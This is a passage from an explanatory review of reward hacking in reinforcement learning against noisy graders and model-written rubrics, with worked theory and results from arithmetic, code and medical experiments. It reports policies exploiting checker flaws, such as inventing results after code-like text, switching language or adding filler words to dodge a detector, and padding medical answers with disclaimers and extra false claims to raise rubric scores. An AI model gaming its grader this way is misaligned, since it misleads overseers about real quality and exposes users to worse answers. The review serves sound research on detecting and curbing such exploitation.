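The human rights court provides something close to this evidence for law. Its judges work from the same case file, so missing context can't easily explain why they differ. They were unanimous on about 93 per cent of the alleged violations, which suggests that most such questions have an answer that trained lawyers can find. The remaining 7 per cent look more like real differences of judgement. Votes were slightly more divided in cases against countries with high democracy scores, which random mistakes wouldn't explain. Xu and colleagues also report more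 division over vulnerable applicants, but this result is less secure because their test statistic of 1.89 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 they give.

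## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect grader

A grader built from expert judgements will make some mistakes, however the laboratory settles its experts' disagreements. Training then reinforces some answers that the grader scored too highly. This usually only slows learning if the mistakes are random, but it can ruin the policy if they follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

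### When the mistakes are random

Suppose every answer is either correct or wrong, and the grader either accepts it (reward 1) or rejects it (reward 0). The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of training depends on the difference between these rates, which statisticians call Youden's index:

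J = TPR − FPR.

The derivation is short. If a share p of the policy's answers are wrong, the average reward is

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR,

and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large GRPO group, correct answers have an average advantage of (TPR − q) / σ and wrong answers have one of (FPR − q) / σ. The gap between them is J / σ, because q cancels. Correct answers therefore gain on wrong ones whenever J is positive.

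Suppose 20 per cent of the policy's answers are correct, and the grader has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, so J is 0.6. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. Most of the rewards go to wrong answers, but correct answers get 43 per cent of the rewards while making up only 20 per cent of the answers. Their average advantage is +0.97, compared with −0.24 for wrong answers. This pushes the policy in the right direction about half as strongly as a perfect grader would, with advantages of +2.00 and −0.50.

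In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

change in p = −(learning rate) × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that, when J is above zero, random mistakes affect how fast the policy learns but not the eventual result. They estimate that at J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.

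They tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, and a program then changed some of those verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the test problems.

| TPR | FPR | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
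| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of the change matches the theory in every row. All the noisy runs were still behind when the experiment stopped after 1,410 updates, so it's unclear whether they would eventually have caught up.

Two rows have the same J but different results. Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are especially dangerous, but their formula suggests that this holds only when fewer than half of the answers are correct. When 12.8 per cent are correct, J / σ is 1.56 for the grader that rejects too much and 0.68 for the one that accepts too much, so the model should learn more than twice as fast from the strict grader. At 50 per cent the two are equal, and above that the model should learn faster from the lenient grader. Strict grading is therefore the safer choice early on or for hard questions.

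The theory also predicts that when a question has several good answers, training concentrates on whichever was most common at the start, even if the grader accepts all of them equally. For example, if the grader scored "in breach" and "not in breach" equally, a policy that began by finding the employee "in breach" slightly more often would end up giving that conclusion nearly every time.

Noise can also do lasting damage if training penalises drift from the original model, as it often does. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles at a level that depends on J, so more training can't make up for a noisier grader. Gupta and Joshi (2026), two independent researchers, surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that tolerance for noise also varies between models. One Qwen model scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40 per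 cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without reversals. A Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

A professional grader's J can be estimated from the same labels used to calculate an agreement rate. If the residents' verdicts are taken as correct, J is about 0.57 for GPT-5.1 and 0.54 for the attending physicians in the Chinese medical cases that Zheng and colleagues studied. By this measure, the model and the attendings would be about equally good sources of reward. But GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the attendings, and if its extra rejections follow a pattern, the theory that assumes random mistakes no longer applies.

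### When the policy can learn the mistakes

A grader's mistake is random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else, such as a word in the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one type of mistake at a time, so they could track the models' true accuracy throughout. Their two models began with about 20 per cent of answers right and reached about 90 per cent when trained with the perfect checker.

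| Mistake built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Changes some verdicts at random | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
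| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost nothing |

Wrongly rejecting answers did surprisingly little harm because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the checker rejected answers in English, nearly every correct answer failed at first. The Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic.

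Wrongly accepting answers was worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3 per cent when the grader wrongly accepted answers with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent when it wrongly accepted answers with "python", compared with 85.6 per cent when it made no mistakes. Accuracy fell less with "Certainly" because answers that opened with it usually went on to do the sum properly. Answers that mentioned Python contained lines of code followed by an invented result, since the model had no way to run the code.

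J does not predict this. Suppose ordinary working gets 20 per cent of sums right, code-like answers get 2 per cent right, and 5 per cent of the untrained policy's answers are code-like. Of these answers, the checker accepts every correct one and only 6 per cent of the wrong ones, so J is 0.94. But code-like answers always earn the reward, while ordinary working earns it one time in five. Training therefore makes code-like answers more common until they replace the rest and accuracy falls to 2 per cent. J falls to zero as this happens and never becomes negative. A policy can learn to write code-like answers much more easily than correct ones, and J doesn't measure how easy a mistake is to exploit.

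Egashira and colleagues propose measuring the "conditional advantage" of a pattern, which is the average advantage that answers containing it would get from a perfect checker. For the code-like answers in the example, it is about −0.44. In further experiments on three-token phrases, rewarding a phrase that was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Rewarding common phrases with a positive conditional advantage mostly led to a plateau, and rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear. Computing this measure requires correct verdicts, so a hospital would first need physicians to grade a sample of answers.

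A grader that makes fewer mistakes can even lead to a worse outcome. The researchers changed the checker that accepted any number near the right one so that it accepted only numbers on one side. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided checker pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A finance grader could have the same effect if it accepted valuations up to 10 per cent above the analyst's figure but none below. For the company worth $1.67 billion, it would accept anything from $1.67 billion to about $1.84 billion, and the policy might learn to inflate its valuations.

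These were deliberately simple mistakes in simple sums, and Egashira and colleagues leave rubric rewards to future work. The studies of rubric graders in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest that the same pattern holds for rubric rewards. In one, researchers gave graders eight biases, and policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 updates. In another, reversing the criteria cut the policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas leaving some out lowered it gradually. In a third, policies exploited graders of every size tested when the graders gave verdicts without reasoning first. Policies trained against graders that did reason first gave answers that fooled both the grader and the stronger judge used for evaluation.

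The evidence is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### A weak and a strong grader on the same medical rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts, using model-written rubrics from *RubricHub*. For each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common grader, and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models more capable than either grader (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the policy's answers during training, but its marks did not affect the reward.

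Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and the strong one on 92.1 per cent. The paper gives the weak grader's false positives (10.3 per cent) and false negatives (6.8 per cent) as shares of all criteria, not of those the panel failed and passed respectively, so J can't be computed without knowing what share the panel passed. J would be positive if that share were anywhere between 10 and 85 per cent, so the theory of random mistakes would predict steady improvement.

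Instead, the weak grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, which the training grader passed at one checkpoint but had failed 25 updates earlier. They calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
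|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, roughly two-thirds of the policy's apparent gains from training against the weak grader were not real, according to the panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise, so a larger policy doesn't solve the problem.

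The rise in this share may overstate how much the policy learned to exploit the grader. Once a policy stops improving, a growing proportion of the criteria it newly satisfies will come from chance differences in wording, and a lenient grader will pass some of these by mistake. The share can therefore grow just because real progress has stopped. The growing gap between the two sets of scores is better evidence of exploitation because it doesn't depend on looking only at newly satisfied criteria.

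HealthBench, with physicians' rubrics and a different grader, gave an outside check on the medical runs:

| Updates | Trained with weak grader | Trained with strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The policy trained against the weak grader peaked at 200 updates and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25 per cent, but the scores it lists give 19). This decline was much milder than the collapse in the arithmetic experiment, and the policy still finished 6.3 points above where it started. Each run was done only once, so repeating them could change these curves.

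### How the graders went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training grader passed a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size.

In 36 per cent of cases, the grader credited an answer that met only some parts of the criterion. A reply might give the dose of paracetamol without saying how often to repeat it, and still get credit for "states the dose and the interval". In 35 per cent, the grader credited something the answer had only implied or left unsupported, such as a recommendation without the required reason. In the remaining 29 per cent, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point. A reply that discussed fever in general might get credit for a criterion about which warning signs need urgent care.

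The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of both graders' mistakes, and those shares hardly changed during training. The first kind looks the easiest to reduce, because a rubric writer can split a criterion in two.

The panel's judgements about what counts as a mistake are open to dispute. Physicians in the Chinese study disagreed about whether implied points should count, so a doctor might have credited some of the "implied" cases.

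Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts about older models' answers. The weak grader was clearly the worst, with a macro-F1 of 76.3, compared with 80.2 for the strong grader and between 79.7 and 80.9 for the panel members. Because the strong grader matches experts about as well as the panel members do, there is no particular reason to believe the panel when it disagrees with the strong grader. The panel rejected 15 to 21 per cent of new credits in the strong medical run, but many of those credits may have been correct.

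### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three expensive models is costly, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no grader. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then measured how probable those answers were for the same policy with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric.

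The gap is normally negative, because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. Suppose the averages are −1.5 without the rubric and −1.2 with it, a gap of −0.3. If training brings them to −1.4 and −1.25, the gap shrinks to −0.15, so the policy's ordinary answers have become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric.

Across the four runs, the correlation between this gap and the panel's scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak grader's scores were still rising at or near the end, so they would not have shown when to stop training.

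In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on the medical prompts when its instructions included the rubric. Training with the weak grader never raised the score above 0.38 for answers written without the rubric. The model could evidently write most of what the rubrics required, and had trouble only working out those requirements from the question. Users don't supply rubrics, so including one in the instructions can't replace training, but the gap shows how much room for improvement the training left.

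### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the policy from the strong medical run. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when judging without it.

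The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated this on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Training-style prompts, before | After | HealthBench prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
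| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Only completeness clearly improved. On the first set of prompts, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers would score higher because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for the first kind and slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for the second. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are about the easiest thing to add to any medical answer and rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent.

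Longer answers also contained more false claims, so a parent who reads the whole reply encounters more of them. This seems to be mostly because longer answers made more claims of every kind, since answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria did not tend to have a higher error rate per claim.

These results cast some doubt on HealthBench as a measure of progress. The policy's HealthBench score rose by about 10 points, while judges without a rubric rated its answers slightly lower overall. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5 per cent of the weight on errors and unwanted content, and the judges' preference for the untrained model was much weaker on its prompts. They preferred that model on 407 (57 per cent) of the 718 prompts that produced a clear winner under both methods. Other methods that report large gains on HealthBench could have the same problem, and the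 score alone wouldn't reveal it.

The judges' instructions also put the trained policy at a disadvantage. Judges had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a defensible view of medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller preference against the trained policy. The effect did not appear in Vanguard's experiment with search queries, where judges without a rubric slightly preferred the answers produced after rubric training, perhaps because a short query leaves little room for padding.

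A stronger grader reduced the harm. The overall rating from GPT-5.4, one of the three judges, fell 2.26 points after medical training with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

### Errors that the rubric doesn't look for

Training does not discourage errors that leave the score unchanged. To measure how often this happens, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in medical answers. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three benchmarks, including 500 from HealthBench. The researchers listed 13 types of clinical error, such as wrong doses, missed contraindications (reasons not to use a treatment) and invented studies. Two models decided which types could apply to an answer, and another model rewrote the answer to include one error without changing the rest. A program checked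 the edits, and a model confirmed that the error was present and could affect care. The benchmark's usual grader then scored the original and edited answers with the usual rubric.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3 per cent of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2 per cent of pairs. Most of the disagreement was over four types of error, such as overconfidence, that may not change the treatment.

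The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarise the scores with an AUROC, which here is the share of pairs the original answer won plus half the share that tied. A rubric whose scores were unaffected by the errors would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, the highest of the three, and HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark with only about two criteria per question, was close to 0.5. Since ties were more common than wins, an AUROC of 0.599 implies that at least about 40 per cent of the HealthBench pairs tied and the original won fewer than 40 per cent. In some pairs, the answer with the planted error scored higher.

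Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion mentioned the fact that had changed. For only 3 of the 13 types of error did the original answer score higher than the altered one most of the time. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the hardest errors to catch, although clinicians agreed that they matter. A reply can meet a criterion such as "explains that the dose depends on the child's weight" whether it recommends 150 milligrams of paracetamol or 1,500. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false answers, removing the criteria that checked specific facts raised the share of ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6 to 39 per cent, which supports this explanation.

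The study scored fixed answers, so it doesn't show that training makes such errors more common. But if a longer answer meets more criteria and includes a wrong dose, training will favour it. The errors were also planted, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder for a rubric to catch.

### How good the remedies are

Using a stronger grader is the remedy with the best evidence, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained otherwise identical policies with a weaker and a stronger grader. The stronger grader removed the upward trend in rejected credits, added 3.9 points to the final HealthBench score and roughly halved the fall in overall quality. However, it costs much more to run, and judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model.

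Adding negative criteria is the obvious response to a rubric that mostly rewards additions, but Mahmoud and colleagues only suggest it as future work. Farrow and colleagues tested something similar without training a model, by giving the grader criteria that named each type of error. The grader then caught 90.6 per cent of invented evidence, 86.4 per cent of needless urgent referrals and 61.8 per cent of wrong treatments. But it also flagged real studies as invented, particularly ones published after its training data ended, so a policy trained on the criterion for invented evidence might learn to avoid recent research. Gunjal and colleagues give another reason for caution. They found that removing pitfall criteria made no difference, although their final test was itself a rubric and might have missed any benefit from them.

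Looking up an answer's claims could catch errors that nobody thought to list. Farrow and colleagues applied an automatic search to 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, and it flagged the planted error in about 78 per cent of them. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3 per cent of the original answers. If those answers were all sound, a check that failed any answer with a flagged claim could have a J as low as about 0.2. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of the flags were probably right, and the true figure is unknown.

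Judging without a rubric revealed a problem that better grading had not fixed. It works best as a check kept separate from the reward, because a model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit that judge. An outside judge can still fail, as in the survey's example of policies that fooled the evaluation judge. Adding more judges may help less than expected, since one study cited by Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

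Stopping early sacrifices little panel reward but also recovers little. With the weak grader and policies of three sizes, stopping when the probability gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 per cent of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for choosing the checkpoint that the training grader scored highest. The gap also measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can help detect when the grader has stopped being useful, but not whether the rubric was wrong. In the strong medical run, the gap kept improving to the end, while the answers grew longer and the judges' overall ratings fell.

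Revising the rubric during training might catch bad habits as they appear. The systems that do this have raised HealthBench scores, but those scores can rise while answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues list updated rubrics among the steps they haven't tried. A revision would have to add penalties for padding and false claims. If it only added harder points to mention, it could make the answers even longer.

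Gupta and Joshi also review methods that adjust training updates for a grader's known error rates. These methods helped when the grader's mistakes were random or fairly simple, but failed when the wrong labels matched the model's own errors. Nobody had tested them on mistakes that a model can exploit.

Egashira and colleagues had more success when they periodically brought back the perfect checker. When they used it for one update in ten, most plateaus only delayed improvement instead of ending it. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one update in two. The policies usually kept the rewarded phrase but learned to combine it with correct working. In medicine or law, the closest equivalent to a perfect checker is an expert. In the earlier example of 80,000 answers, expert grading would cost about $67,000 for a tenth of them and $333,000 for half. That might be affordable,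 but nobody knows whether either proportion would be enough for a real rubric.

### Whether experts prefer the trained models

None of these sources, including Gupta and Joshi's survey, reports a blinded test in which doctors, lawyers or financial analysts compared a model trained this way with the original. Mahmoud and colleagues used other models as judges. The clinicians in Farrow and colleagues' study reviewed planted errors in an existing model's answers, and Rad's and Egashira's teams worked with code and arithmetic.

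Asking experts to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's wouldn't be expensive. About 200 comparisons would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 60 to 40 preference. At $100 an hour, they would cost around $1,700 if each took five minutes, or $20,000 if each took an hour. Keeping the experts blind would be harder, because the trained model's answers are nearly three times as long and so easy to recognise. One solution is to add a third set of answers, from the original model with instructions to write at the same length as the trained one. If doctors preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's usual answers but not to its longer ones, the training would have taught the model little except to write more.
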